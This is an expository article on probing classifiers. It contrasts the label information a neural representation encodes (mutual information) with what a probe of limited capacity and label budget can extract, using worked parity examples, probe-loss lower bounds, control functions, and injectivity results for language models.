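# Encoded and accessible label information in learned representations: measuring each with probes of different capacity and different numbers of labels

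## What it means for a representation to encode a label and to make it accessible

In machine learning, a probe is a classifier trained to predict some property of an input from the internal activity of a neural network. The property might be the part of speech of a word, the sentiment of a film review or the colour of a piece on a game board, and its value is the label. If a probe predicts the label well, the network's activity contains information about it. But a single accuracy score doesn't show both how much information there is in total and how hard it is for a classifier to learn to extract it. The activity can contain all the information needed to determine the label even when that information is very hard to extract.

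### Representations and probes

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, called its activations, and passes them on. The activations at a chosen layer form a vector R, which is a representation of the input.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, describes the usual procedure, which starts with a network already trained on a task, such as judging whether a text is positive or negative. Researchers run labelled inputs through the network, record the representation R of each one, and train a second classifier, the probe, to predict the label Y from R. The label can be unrelated to the network's task, such as the part of speech of each word. The network's weights stay frozen, so the probe can use only information already in the representations. The researchers then score the probe on examples held out from its training.

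Two choices shape the score. One is the probe family, the set of functions that the probe may learn. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe the two common families. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations and turns it into a prediction; with two possible labels it is usually a logistic probe, which gives label 1 the probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(w·R + b))),

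where training sets the weights w and the constant b. A multilayer probe puts hidden layers in between and can learn curved and conditional rules. It is the richer family, with more capacity. The other choice is the label budget n, the number of labelled examples in the training set.

Belinkov found that researchers often took good probe results as evidence of the "quality", "readability" or "extractability" of information without defining these words, and took bad results to mean that the property was absent. But a bad result doesn't establish absence. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that nonlinear methods can accurately recover a property even when a linear probe scores low. Information theory provides a firmer basis for interpreting probe scores.

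### Entropy, log loss and mutual information

Entropy measures how uncertain a label is before anyone looks at the representation:

H(Y) = Σ p(y) · log₂(1/p(y)),

where the sum runs over the possible labels. A label that is 0 or 1 with equal chance has an entropy of 1 bit. If one value turns up 90% of the time the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, and if it always turns up the entropy is zero. Entropy is also a lower bound on the average number of bits that anyone needs to communicate the label.

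Log loss is the average, over all examples, of minus the logarithm of the probability that a predictor gave to the true label. With logarithms to base 2, it is measured in bits. A probe that always gives each of two labels a probability of 0.5 has a log loss of 1 bit. The loss on a single example is 0.15 bits if the true label got a probability of 0.9 and 3.32 bits if it got 0.1, so confident mistakes raise the average a lot. Accuracy counts only how often the true label got the higher probability.

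Now imagine an ideal predictor, with no limit on the functions it may use, the examples it has seen or the time it takes. The lowest log loss it can reach from R is the conditional entropy H(Y|R), the uncertainty that remains once R is known. The mutual information is the drop:

I(Y;R) = H(Y) − H(Y|R).

It is zero when R says nothing about the label, and equal to H(Y) when R settles it.

### Two quantities, one of them relative

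Encoded information is the mutual information I(Y;R). No probe appears in its definition. It depends only on how labels and representations vary together.

Mutual information with the label is a clean measure of what a representation encodes, but it is unhelpful for many purposes. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, object that it does not account for how many examples or how much computation a learner would need. They add that a representation can never score higher than the input it is computed from. By the data processing inequality, no computation on the input can raise its mutual information with the label, so raw pixels encode at least as much about what a photograph shows as any layer of any image model does.

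*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard example of intercepting an opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt them, but a reader with an ordinary computer and no key learns practically nothing from them. Decrypting the messages adds no mutual information, but it makes them useful. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about randomness, since the output of a strong pseudorandom generator looks like pure noise to any observer who has realistic computing power and lacks the seed.

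Accessible information is the part that a limited learner does get out. For a probe family F, a training algorithm T and a label budget n, it is

H(Y) − L(F, T, n),

where L is the average held-out log loss of the trained probe. If the difference is negative, the probe does worse than a guesser who ignores R and states the base rates, and the accessible information counts as zero. All three arguments matter, and "accessible" with none of them specified has no definite meaning. Two special cases have names of their own: with unlimited labels and perfect training only the family matters, and the quantity becomes usable information, while a plot of L against n is a loss-data curve.

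Barez and colleagues use "encoded" more strictly. They distinguish a property that is encoded in a representation from one that is merely computable from it, and worry that a powerful probe shows only that the property is computable. Under the mutual information definition, this distinction doesn't exist, because any property that can be computed from R is encoded in R. Their concern is still valid, but it is about accessibility.

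### A worked example: parity and a noisy label

Whitney and colleagues built a small case in which the two quantities lead to opposite conclusions. In a 20-bit version, the input is a string of random bits, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The label is the parity of the bits at a fixed subset of at least two positions, so it is 1 if an odd number of those bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The person training the probe does not know the subset. The label is 0 or 1 equally often, so H(Y) is 1 bit.

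Representation A is the 20 raw bits. They determine the label exactly, so A encodes 1 bit. Representation B is a single bit, the label itself after a random flip that happens 10% of the time. The uncertainty that remains is

0.1 · log₂(1/0.1) + 0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) ≈ 0.47 bits,

so B encodes about 0.53 bits. By encoded information, A is nearly twice as good.

A probe on B only has to learn whether the bit tends to match the label or oppose it. A majority vote over five labelled examples gets this right 99.1% of the time, which gives an expected accuracy of 89.3%. More labels cannot raise accuracy above 90%. Log loss needs slightly more labels to converge, because the probe must also estimate how often the bit matches the label. Consider a probe that adds one match and one mismatch to the observed counts to avoid overconfidence. If all five examples match, it gives the matching label a probability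 of 6/7, and its log loss is 0.48 bits, against a minimum of 0.47. Averaged over all possible outcomes for the five examples, this probe extracts 0.44 bits.

On A, the right method is algebra. Write the unknown subset as 20 unknowns, each 1 if the position belongs to the subset and 0 if not. Every labelled example is then a linear equation in binary arithmetic, where 1 + 1 = 0. A three-bit version shows how it goes. The inputs 110, 011 and 111 come with labels 1, 1 and 0, which gives

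s₁ + s₂ = 1,
s₂ + s₃ = 1,
s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0.

Adding the top equation to the bottom one leaves s₃ = 1. The middle equation then gives s₂ = 0, and the top one gives s₁ = 1, so the subset is positions 1 and 3. With 20 unknowns, this method, called Gaussian elimination, needs 20 independent examples, meaning that no example's input is a sum of others. Once it has them, the probe is right every time.

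Until then it has very little. Suppose all subsets are equally likely beforehand. Ten independent examples leave 1,024 candidates, and exactly half of these predict 1 for all but about one in a thousand new inputs, so accuracy is 50.05%. Nineteen independent examples leave two candidates, which agree on half of all inputs, so accuracy is 75%. The twentieth leaves only the correct candidate, so accuracy is 100%.

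The first 20 random examples are linearly independent only about 29% of the time, but a few extra examples usually fix this. The method fails only if some nonempty pattern of positions has even parity on every example. A given nonempty pattern has even parity on one random example with probability 1/2, and on all of 30 examples with probability 2⁻³⁰. There are 2²⁰ − 1 such patterns, so the chance that any of them has even parity on all 30 examples is below 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%. *A Simple Proof for the Existence of "Good" Pairs of Nested Lattices* (2012) uses the same counting argument for random matrices in general.

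B is far ahead with five labels, but A is far ahead with 30. Because of this reversal, Whitney and colleagues distrust any ranking of representations made at one arbitrary number of labels.

### The same bits under a different training algorithm

Gaussian elimination is an unusual way to train a probe. Most probes learn by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training examples, and this can fail completely for parity. Abbe and Sandon (2018), in *Provable limitations of deep learning*, trained a network with three hidden layers of 128 units on 1,000 images of a 13-by-13 grid, in which each square was black with probability one half. The label was whether the number of black squares was odd or even. The network learned its training images but did no better than guessing on new ones, even though 1,000 examples are far more than Gaussian elimination needs to solve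 for the 169 unknowns, one per square.

Capacity is not the obstacle either. Abbe and Sandon point out that one can always set a network's weights to compute parity from the start. Training has trouble finding those weights because, as *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) explains, a guess at the subset that is wrong in one position is as uncorrelated with the label as one that is wrong everywhere. Elimination avoids this problem by combining examples, whereas the learner in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) receives only a gradient averaged over them. Gradient descent does not always fail, since Abbe and Sandon also argue that it can learn parity from a carefully chosen starting point. This is another reason to name the algorithm when reporting what a probe could not find.

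### What a logistic probe gets from the raw bits

No number of labels helps a logistic probe on representation A. Among inputs with label 1, any single bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, because the other bits in the subset can make up the parity. (This requires a subset of at least two positions, since with only one the bit would be the label.) The same holds among inputs with label 0, so both classes have the same average input, one half in every position.

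*LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from representations, proves that if the class averages coincide, no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant answer, for any loss that is convex in the predictor's output. Log loss is convex in a logistic probe's weighted sum. The proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. A linear probe's average loss on a class is therefore at least what it would be if every input in the class sat at the class average. Here the two class averages are the same, so the probe would give every input the same answer. The best such answer is a probability of one half for each label, which has a loss of 1 bit. The accessible information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

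A linear threshold rule can still predict parity more accurately than chance. When the subset has two positions, the rule "predict 1 unless both bits are 0" is right on three of the four combinations. It is a linear threshold rule because it checks whether the sum of the bits reaches 1. When the subset is all 20 positions, the rule "odd if fewer than ten bits are 1" is right 58.8% of the time. Minsky and Papert proved that a perceptron, the simplest linear threshold unit, cannot compute parity. Aspnes, Beigel and colleagues, in *The Expressive Power of Voting Polynomials*, worked out how well a perceptron can approximate it.

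The rule with 75% accuracy does not lower the log loss because the weighted sum that sets a logistic probe's prediction also sets its confidence. Suppose the sum is −1 for the pair 00, which favours label 0, and +1 for the pairs 01 and 10. Linearity then makes it +3 for the pair 11, whose true label is 0. The log loss is 0.45 bits on each of the three pairs the probe gets right and 4.40 bits on the one it gets wrong, an average of 1.44 bits, which is worse than using no probe. Training on log loss drives the weights to zero instead. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that, similarly, when the two classes have equal averages, a fully fitted logistic probe outputs a constant, though other linear scores may still rank the classes better than chance and a nonlinear probe may recover the label.

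*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) recounts experiments on a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes reached only 62–75% accuracy when predicting whether a piece was black or white, but 99% at the fourth layer when predicting whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. Colour is in effect the parity of ownership and turn, so given whose turn it is, either label determines the other. A researcher who had probed only for colour might have concluded that the network represented the board poorly.

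### Four corners

So far, the training algorithm, the richness of the probe and the number of labels it gets have all varied. Combining the last two gives four cases, each of which can be used to answer a different question. The bits in the table come from the worked example, where "few" means five labels and "many" means 30 or more. The simple probe is logistic, and the rich probe on A is the one that solves for the subset.

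| | Few labels | Many labels |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple probe** | Can a learner pick up a simple rule from a handful of examples? A: 0 bits. B: about 0.44 bits. | How well does the best simple rule predict the label? A: 0 bits. B: rising to 0.53 bits. |
| **Rich probe** | Does a wider choice of rules help when examples are scarce? A: practically 0 bits. B: about 0.44 bits. | How much information is there to find? A: 1 bit. B: rising to 0.53 bits. |

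B has the same entries in both rows because it is a single bit, and a logistic probe can already express every way of predicting from one bit. A shows label information in only one of the four cells, so anyone who tested the two representations only in the other three would conclude that A has none.

Researchers first train a rich probe on many labels, which comes closest to measuring all the encoded information and gives a ceiling for the other results. If a logistic probe extracts 0 bits, a ceiling of 1 bit suggests that the information is there but the logistic probe can't extract it, while a ceiling of zero suggests that there is little or nothing to extract. Next, researchers keep the labels plentiful and restrict the probe family to see how much a simpler rule can extract. Then they hold the family fixed and vary the number of labels, recording the loss at each size. Adding up those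 losses gives a description length, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations. This total includes the probe's losses while it is learning as well as its remaining errors. If researchers choose a target loss in advance, the same curve also gives the number of labels or bits a probe needs to reach it. They need all these figures to compare representations and to say for which probes and numbers of labels the comparison holds. The last step is to test whether the network itself uses the information. Researchers have to intervene on the network to find out because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a representation can carry leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

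## Estimating how much label information is encoded

Researchers train the best probe they can and use its log loss to put a lower bound on the encoded information, I(Y;R), because nobody can train the ideal predictor that defines it.

### The procedure

Researchers estimate the label entropy H(Y) from how often each label occurs. They divide the labelled examples into training, validation and test sets, and train probes of increasing capacity on the full training set. They pick the probe with the lowest log loss on the validation set, measure its loss on the test set, and subtract that loss from H(Y).

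Researchers choose the probe by its loss on a validation set, because choosing the one with the lowest test loss would favour a probe that happened to suit the test examples. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) trained 50 probes for each estimate, with randomly chosen depths, widths and dropout rates (dropout switches off random units during training to limit overfitting). They selected the probe with the lowest validation loss and used only that probe's test loss in the estimate.

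The probe's loss is subtracted from the label's entropy because some labels are easy to predict without the representation. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) gives the extreme case of a label that never changes. A probe predicts it with zero loss, but its entropy is also zero, so the representation encodes 0 bits about it.

Accuracy can't replace log loss in this estimate, because probes with the same accuracy can have different log losses. Suppose two labels are equally common, and a probe always gives its preferred label a probability of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time. Its log loss is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. A second probe gives the correct label a probability of 1 on 80% of the examples and gives each label a probability of 0.5 on the rest. It is also right 90% of the time, but its log loss is 0.20 bits, so the estimate is 0.80 bits. *Understanding Probe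 Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Choi, Jung and Watanabe, 2023) proves that accuracy constrains the estimate only loosely. In the early layers of a speech model, their richer probe had slightly lower accuracy than a linear one but gave a higher estimate.

### Why the estimate is a lower bound

Let p(y|r) be the true probability of label y given the representation r, and q(y|r) the probability that the probe assigns. With E for the average over all examples, the probe's expected log loss is

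L(q) = E[log₂ 1/q(y|r)]
= E[log₂ 1/p(y|r)] + E[log₂ p(y|r)/q(y|r)]
= H(Y|R) + D.

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and the predicted distribution, averaged over representations. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the probe's probabilities are exactly right. Subtracting both sides from H(Y) gives

H(Y) − L(q) = I(Y;R) − D ≤ I(Y;R).

The estimate therefore falls short of the encoded information by exactly D.

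Representation B from the earlier example is the label with a 10% chance of a flip. Suppose a probe assigns a probability of 0.7 to the bit matching the label, instead of the true 0.9. Its accuracy is still 90%, the best possible, but its log loss is 0.64 bits, compared with a minimum of 0.47. The resulting estimate is 0.36 bits, while B encodes 0.53, and the difference of 0.17 bits is the divergence.

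The bound holds for the average loss over the population of examples. Training loss can't replace this average, because a probe that memorises its training set can reach zero training loss whatever R encodes. Test loss estimates the average from a sample, so it has sampling error. If losses on individual examples have a standard deviation of 1 bit, a test set of 10,000 examples gives a standard error of 0.01 bits.

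This method is attractive because it needs only an ordinary classifier. *Rethinking Speech Representation Aggregation in Speech Enhancement* (2026) applies the same bound to phonemes in noisy speech, because computing mutual information directly is intractable for long continuous vectors.

### Choosing among probes

Suppose H(Y) is 1 bit, and three probes of increasing richness have test losses of 0.60, 0.35 and 0.30 bits. The estimates are

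1 − 0.60 = 0.40 bits,
1 − 0.35 = 0.65 bits,
1 − 0.30 = 0.70 bits.

Sampling error aside, all three estimates are valid lower bounds, so the highest is the most informative. R encodes at least 0.70 bits about the label and at most 1 bit, which is the label's entropy. The conditional entropy H(Y|R) is the same for all three probes, so their losses differ only through the divergence D. The simplest probe's divergence is 0.30 bits larger than the richest probe's, which could be anything from 0 to 0.30 bits.

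The best probe for estimating encoded information is the one with the lowest held-out loss, however complex it is. Pimentel and colleagues argued for this against a common preference for simple probes. The disagreement is about whether the aim is to measure encoded or accessible information. When labels are scarce, a large probe can overfit, and a smaller one then gives a tighter lower bound on the encoded information.

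Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, point out that because L = H(Y) − I(Y;R) + D, a low loss can come from a representation that encodes a lot about the labels (high I(Y;R)) or from a probe that fits well (low D). For a single representation, I(Y;R) is fixed, so a lower loss always means a better fit. Between two representations, both terms can differ, so one may have a lower loss only because the probe fits it better.

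### When the estimate has levelled off

In the example, the last increase in probe richness still raised the estimate by 0.05 bits, well above the sampling error of 0.01, so the estimate had not levelled off. The search should continue with larger probes, longer training and different architectures until several changes in a row each gain less than the sampling error. The same check applies to the number of labels. If the best probe does clearly better with all the training labels than with half of them, more labels would probably raise the estimate further.

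Choi and colleagues tested three kinds of probe, in order of increasing capacity, on XLS-R, a 24-layer speech model, using recordings each labeled with one of 76 words. The first probe was linear, the second had a hidden layer of 1,000 units, and the third was all the later layers of the network, retrained to act as the probe. The estimates of label information rose in that order.

A plateau shows only that these probes have stopped improving. In the parity example, probes trained by gradient descent could level off at an estimate of 0 bits, so a low estimate does not prove that the information is absent. *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions* (2020) shows that no estimator can guarantee an accurate estimate of mutual information from samples without assumptions about the distribution.

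McAllester and Stratos (2018) proved in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if a method computes a lower bound on mutual information from N examples, and is right with 99% confidence whatever the distribution, the bound will almost never exceed 2 ln N + 5 nats. With 10,000 examples, that is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. This is a serious obstacle to measuring how much a representation encodes about a whole paragraph, where the amount can be hundreds of bits. It hardly matters for a label with 16 possible values, whose entropy is at most 4 bits.

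### A representation cannot encode more than its input

The data-processing inequality sets a ceiling from the other side. Let X be the input and R a representation that the network computes from it. Anyone who knows X can work out R, so R adds nothing to X, and I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;X). The same quantity also splits in another way:

I(Y;X,R) = I(Y;R) + I(Y;X|R).

The last term is what the input would still add for someone who already has the representation. It can't be negative, so

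I(Y;R) ≤ I(Y;X).

The inequality applies at every layer, so encoded information can only stay level or fall as the input passes through the network. Yet linear probes in the study by Choi and colleagues gave their highest estimates for words in the middle layers. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the middle layers arranging the information in a form that a linear probe can use, which shrinks D. When they made the word task easier, the estimates became mostly level across layers.

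When different inputs always produce different representations, the network is injective. R then determines X, the term I(Y;X|R) is zero, and R encodes exactly as much about every label as the input does. Pimentel and colleagues applied this to BERT, a language model that reads a whole sentence at once and produces a vector for each word. They assumed that no two words in context, whether in different sentences or at different positions, ever get the same vector. There are only countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors, so even vectors drawn at random would coincide with probability zero. (They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic.)

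Under that assumption, a single word's vector identifies its whole sentence. BERT's vectors therefore encode exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence contains, and we can conclude this without training a probe.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues still wanted to put their estimates in perspective. They compared R with c(R), where the control function c deliberately discards part of the representation. Their controls kept the identity of the word and dropped its context. "Love" then gets the same vector whether it is a noun or a verb. The gain is the information lost by applying the control:

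gain = I(Y;R) − I(Y;c(R)) = H(Y|c(R)) − H(Y|R).

By the data-processing inequality, a representation R has at least as much information about the label as any function c(R) of it. "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" estimates the difference by training one probe on c(R) and another on R, then subtracting the second loss from the first. This estimate is not a lower bound, because its error is the difference between two divergences, one for each probe, and can be positive or negative.

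They probed multilingual BERT in eleven languages, using probes with several layers. The labels were the part of speech and the dependency label, which is the grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, such as subject or object. In the main control, they replaced each BERT vector with a fastText vector, which is fixed for each word and draws on the letter sequences in the word. The table gives losses and estimated gains in bits, and also gives each gain as a share of the label's entropy. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

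| Language | Part of speech: loss from BERT | Part of speech: loss from fastText | Part of speech: gain | Dependency label: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
| Indonesian | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
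| Korean | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

For part of speech, BERT gave a higher estimate than the control in only five of the eleven languages. Most of the information needed to tag a word is in the word itself, so Pimentel and colleagues concluded that the task reveals little about how a model represents context. For dependency labels, BERT gave a higher estimate in every language, but the largest gain, in English, was 12% of the label's entropy of 4.48 bits, or about 16% of the 3.48 bits recovered from fastText.

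If BERT's vectors identify the word, the negative gains can't be real. In Turkish, the BERT probe's loss was 0.13 bits higher than the fastText probe's, so the BERT probe's divergence must be at least 0.13 bits. The fastText result also gives a higher lower bound on the information BERT encodes. The label's entropy is 3.03 bits and the fastText probe's loss was 0.23, so the word alone carries at least 3.03 − 0.23 = 2.80 bits. BERT must encode at least as much, although its own probe recovered only 2.67.

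A second control shows how large such gaps can be. It represented each word by an index, whose vector the probe had to learn from scratch. An index and a fastText vector both identify the word, so they should encode the same information. In Tamil, with 6,329 training words, the loss was 1.57 bits with indices and 0.47 bits with fastText vectors. The extra 1.10 bits come from the difficulty of learning about each word separately, since the probe learns nothing about the index of a word that isn't in the training data.

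With perfect probes, the gain would equal the information that the sentence adds about the label once the word is known. This amount is a property of the language, so it would be the same for any injective network. Pimentel and colleagues drew this conclusion themselves and urged researchers to study how easily the information can be extracted instead. Pimentel and Cotterell later proposed Bayesian mutual information, which allows for a learner's background knowledge and limited data, as described in *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026).

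### Proofs that language models are injective

Pimentel and colleagues assumed that different inputs have different representations. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most current chatbots, in which the vector at each position can depend only on the text up to that point. Their theorem concerns the vector at the last position of a prompt, which depends on the whole prompt.

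The proof takes two different prompts and treats the squared distance between their vectors as a function of the network's weights. Every operation in the network is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point, so this function is real-analytic too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that weights drawn from a continuous distribution land in with probability zero. Nikolaou and colleagues showed that the function is not zero everywhere by constructing weights that separate the prompts, for example by having one attention head carry the first differing word to the last position. Prompts have a maximum length and the vocabulary is finite, so there are finitely many pairs of prompts, and the probability that any pair shares a vector is still zero. They also showed that this probability remains zero after training by gradient descent.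 The trained network therefore gives every prompt a different vector with probability one.

The theorem also holds before training, so a network with random weights encodes everything the prompt contains about every label, just as it does after training. Mutual information therefore can't show what the network has learned.

Nikolaou and colleagues also searched for collisions, pairs of prompts with the same vector, and found none. They first compared all pairs of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, in each of six models. They then took the ten prompts whose vectors were closest together and added every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), which made more than 343 billion pairs per model.

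Their algorithm, SIPIT, uses the theorem to recover a prompt from the vectors at every position of one layer. It works from left to right, trying candidate tokens at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. On 100 prompts of 20 tokens, it recovered every token from the small version of GPT-2 in 28 seconds on average, while trying candidates in random order took over an hour. The last vector alone also identifies the prompt, but there is still no efficient method for recovering the prompt from it. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also notes that injectivity guarantees one correct answer, and that computing it is the difficult part.

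The theorem does not cover BERT, which reads in both directions. In a decoder-only model, the vector at any position before the last can encode only information from the current token and the text before it, so a probe on the first word of "love is blind" can use only "love". *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the theorem from internal vectors to the probabilities that the model gives to possible next tokens.

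### When information can be lost

All these proofs treat activations as exact real numbers, but computers round them. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, proved that some pairs of different sequences get vectors that grow arbitrarily close as the sequences lengthen. The proof assumes that the influence of position fades with distance. They also gave Gemma 7B two strings of ones, one a digit longer than the other. At around 50 digits, the gap between the final vectors was close to the smallest difference the computer's number format could register. In a copying task, adding commas after every third digit kept the vectors apart. These results are consistent with injectivity, which requires only that the distance be above zero.

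Whether collisions occur can depend on how coarsely values are rounded and which values are rounded. In *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, von Strauss (2025) found no collisions in LLaMA-3 and Qwen models at full precision or with activations rounded to 8 bits, but found a small number at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found none after rounding the weights to 4 bits, but the activations could still take finer values. The guarantee for training also assumes smooth updates, and von Strauss points out that it does not cover clipping weights or training at low precision.

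According to *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), if a network has no randomness and its units respond with strictly increasing functions such as the sigmoid, the mutual information between input and layer is constant for discrete inputs and infinite for continuous ones. *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019) notes that this mutual information becomes meaningful only when something in the system discards information, such as noise added to each unit.

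In some studies, the information loss comes from the way it is measured. *Learning is Forgetting* (2026) describes language model training as lossy compression, which seems to conflict with injectivity. It estimates entropy with a smoothed form of binning, which groups nearby activations. Different vectors can fall in the same bin, so a network can lose information at that resolution even if its exact activations preserve all of it.

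Pooling, which combines many vectors into one, can discard information. The average of fixed word vectors is the same for "dog bites man" and "man bites dog", so it encodes nothing about who bit whom. In *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ask whether image models encode which features belong to the same object, such as whether the circle or the square is blue. The models produce a vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole. Huang and colleagues subtracted probe losses from label entropy, as above, using linear, quadratic, deep and attention-based probes. The probes recovered nearly all of the information about which objects were present from the full set of patch vectors, but less than half of it from the summary vector. Huang and colleagues conclude that the summary vector encodes less than half of this information, but their estimate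 is a lower bound, so it shows only that their probes could not extract more.

Compressing vectors to fewer dimensions or a small set of codes and deliberately removing a concept both raise the question of how much label information remains. Removal methods such as LEACE prevent linear probes from recovering the concept but do not necessarily destroy the information. A high-capacity probe trained on many labels is a useful check, because if it can recover the concept, the removal was incomplete.

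### The same information at different accuracies

Tschannen, Djolonga and colleagues (2019) showed in *On Mutual Information Maximization for Representation Learning* that an injective network can still make information much easier or harder to extract. They split MNIST images of handwritten digits into top and bottom halves. An encoder that was invertible by design turned the 392 pixels of the top half into 392 new numbers, and a linear classifier trained on all the available labels predicted the digit from them. On the raw pixels, a linear classifier reached about 85% accuracy. Small nonlinear networks trained directly on the half-images reached about 94%, so the pixels contained label information that a linear classifier could not use.

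In the first experiment, Tschannen and colleagues trained two invertible encoders, one for each half of an image, to maximise an estimate of the mutual information between their outputs. The true mutual information could not change, because invertible encoders lose no information. But the estimate rose during training, and so did the accuracy of a linear classifier on the encoded top half, which exceeded the accuracy on raw pixels.

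The second experiment instead trained the encoder to make the digit harder for a linear classifier to predict. A linear layer learned to predict the digit from the encoder's output, while the encoder learned to make that layer spread its predictions evenly over all ten digits. The encoder started close to a plain copy of the pixels, with a linear classification accuracy of about 85%. After training, a separate linear classifier trained on the frozen output did significantly worse than one trained on raw pixels. Tschannen and colleagues tracked the mutual information between the two halves of the image, but the same argument applies to the digit. Anyone can recover the half-image from the encoder's output, so the output encodes exactly as much about the digit at the end of training as at the start.

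The PNG format compresses an image without losing any information, but a linear classifier would probably do worse on the compressed file than on the pixels.

In a further experiment, Tschannen and colleagues used encoders that could discard information. They added random noise to the images, so an encoder could keep the mutual information at its maximum only by preserving the noise too. As linear accuracy rose during training, the encoders became steadily harder to invert numerically, apparently because they were suppressing much of the noise.

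## Measuring accessibility by limiting the probe

Tschannen and colleagues changed how well a linear classifier could predict a digit from an encoder's output without changing the information the output encoded. Researchers measure this kind of change by restricting the probe to a stated family and finding the lowest log loss that any probe in the family can achieve.

### Usable information

Let V be a probe family. Xu and colleagues define the conditional V-entropy as the lowest expected log loss that probes in V can reach from R:

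H_V(Y|R) = inf E[log₂ 1/f(Y|R)],

where f ranges over all the probes in V. The infimum, inf, is like a minimum except that probes may only approach it. H_V(Y) is the lowest loss for probes that never see R and so give the same probabilities every time. Usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(R→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R).

Xu and colleagues require the probe family to include probes that ignore R. If a probe in the family gives certain probabilities for one input, some probe in the family must give those same probabilities for every input. A linear probe ignores R when its weights are zero and only its constants remain. This condition ensures that usable information is never negative.

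If the family contains every possible function, the best probe gives exactly the true probabilities, and usable information equals the mutual information I(Y;R). A smaller family may not contain that probe. For probes whose constants can reproduce any base rates, H_V(Y) equals H(Y), and

I_V(R→Y) = I(Y;R) − D_V,

where D_V is the smallest divergence from the true probabilities that the family allows. Usable information is then at most the encoded information, and adding functions to the family can only raise it.

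Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase when a network processes its input. Take two random bits a and b, and let the label be their parity. A logistic probe on a and b extracts 0 bits. Now suppose that the next layer passes on a and b and adds their product ab. The sum a + b − 2ab equals the parity in all four cases, so a logistic probe can use the weighted sum

k(a + b − 2ab − ½).

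The logistic probe gives the true label a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−k/2)), which approaches 1 as k grows. The new layer therefore raises the information usable by logistic probes from 0 to 1 bit, even though a and b already determined everything in it. Xu and colleagues regard this increase as the purpose of representation learning.

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) points out that whether two representations count as similar also depends on the predictor family. No linear map turns (a, b) into (a, b, ab), so the two count as different when predictors must be linear, but a small network can convert either into the other.

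Usable information comes with an estimation guarantee that mutual information lacks. Xu and colleagues prove that if all log probabilities lie between −B and B, the value computed from N examples is, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, within

4𝓡 + 2B√(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

of the true value. Here 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well the family can fit random noise. The guarantee is loose. With 10,000 examples, 95% confidence and B equal to 5 nats, the second term alone is 0.27 nats, or 0.39 bits. It halves each time the number of examples quadruples.

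### A ladder of probe families

Researchers fix a large label budget, so that a high loss reflects the family more than a shortage of examples. They then train probes from a series of increasingly rich families:

1. **Low-rank linear probes.** A linear probe multiplies the d activations by a matrix W with one row for each of K labels. A probe of rank r writes W as a K-by-r matrix times an r-by-d matrix, so it can use only r weighted sums of the activations.
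2. **Linear probes** with no limit on rank.
3. **Probes with one hidden layer.**
4. **Probes with two hidden layers.**

For each family, researchers subtract the test loss from H(Y), as before, and they report every result.

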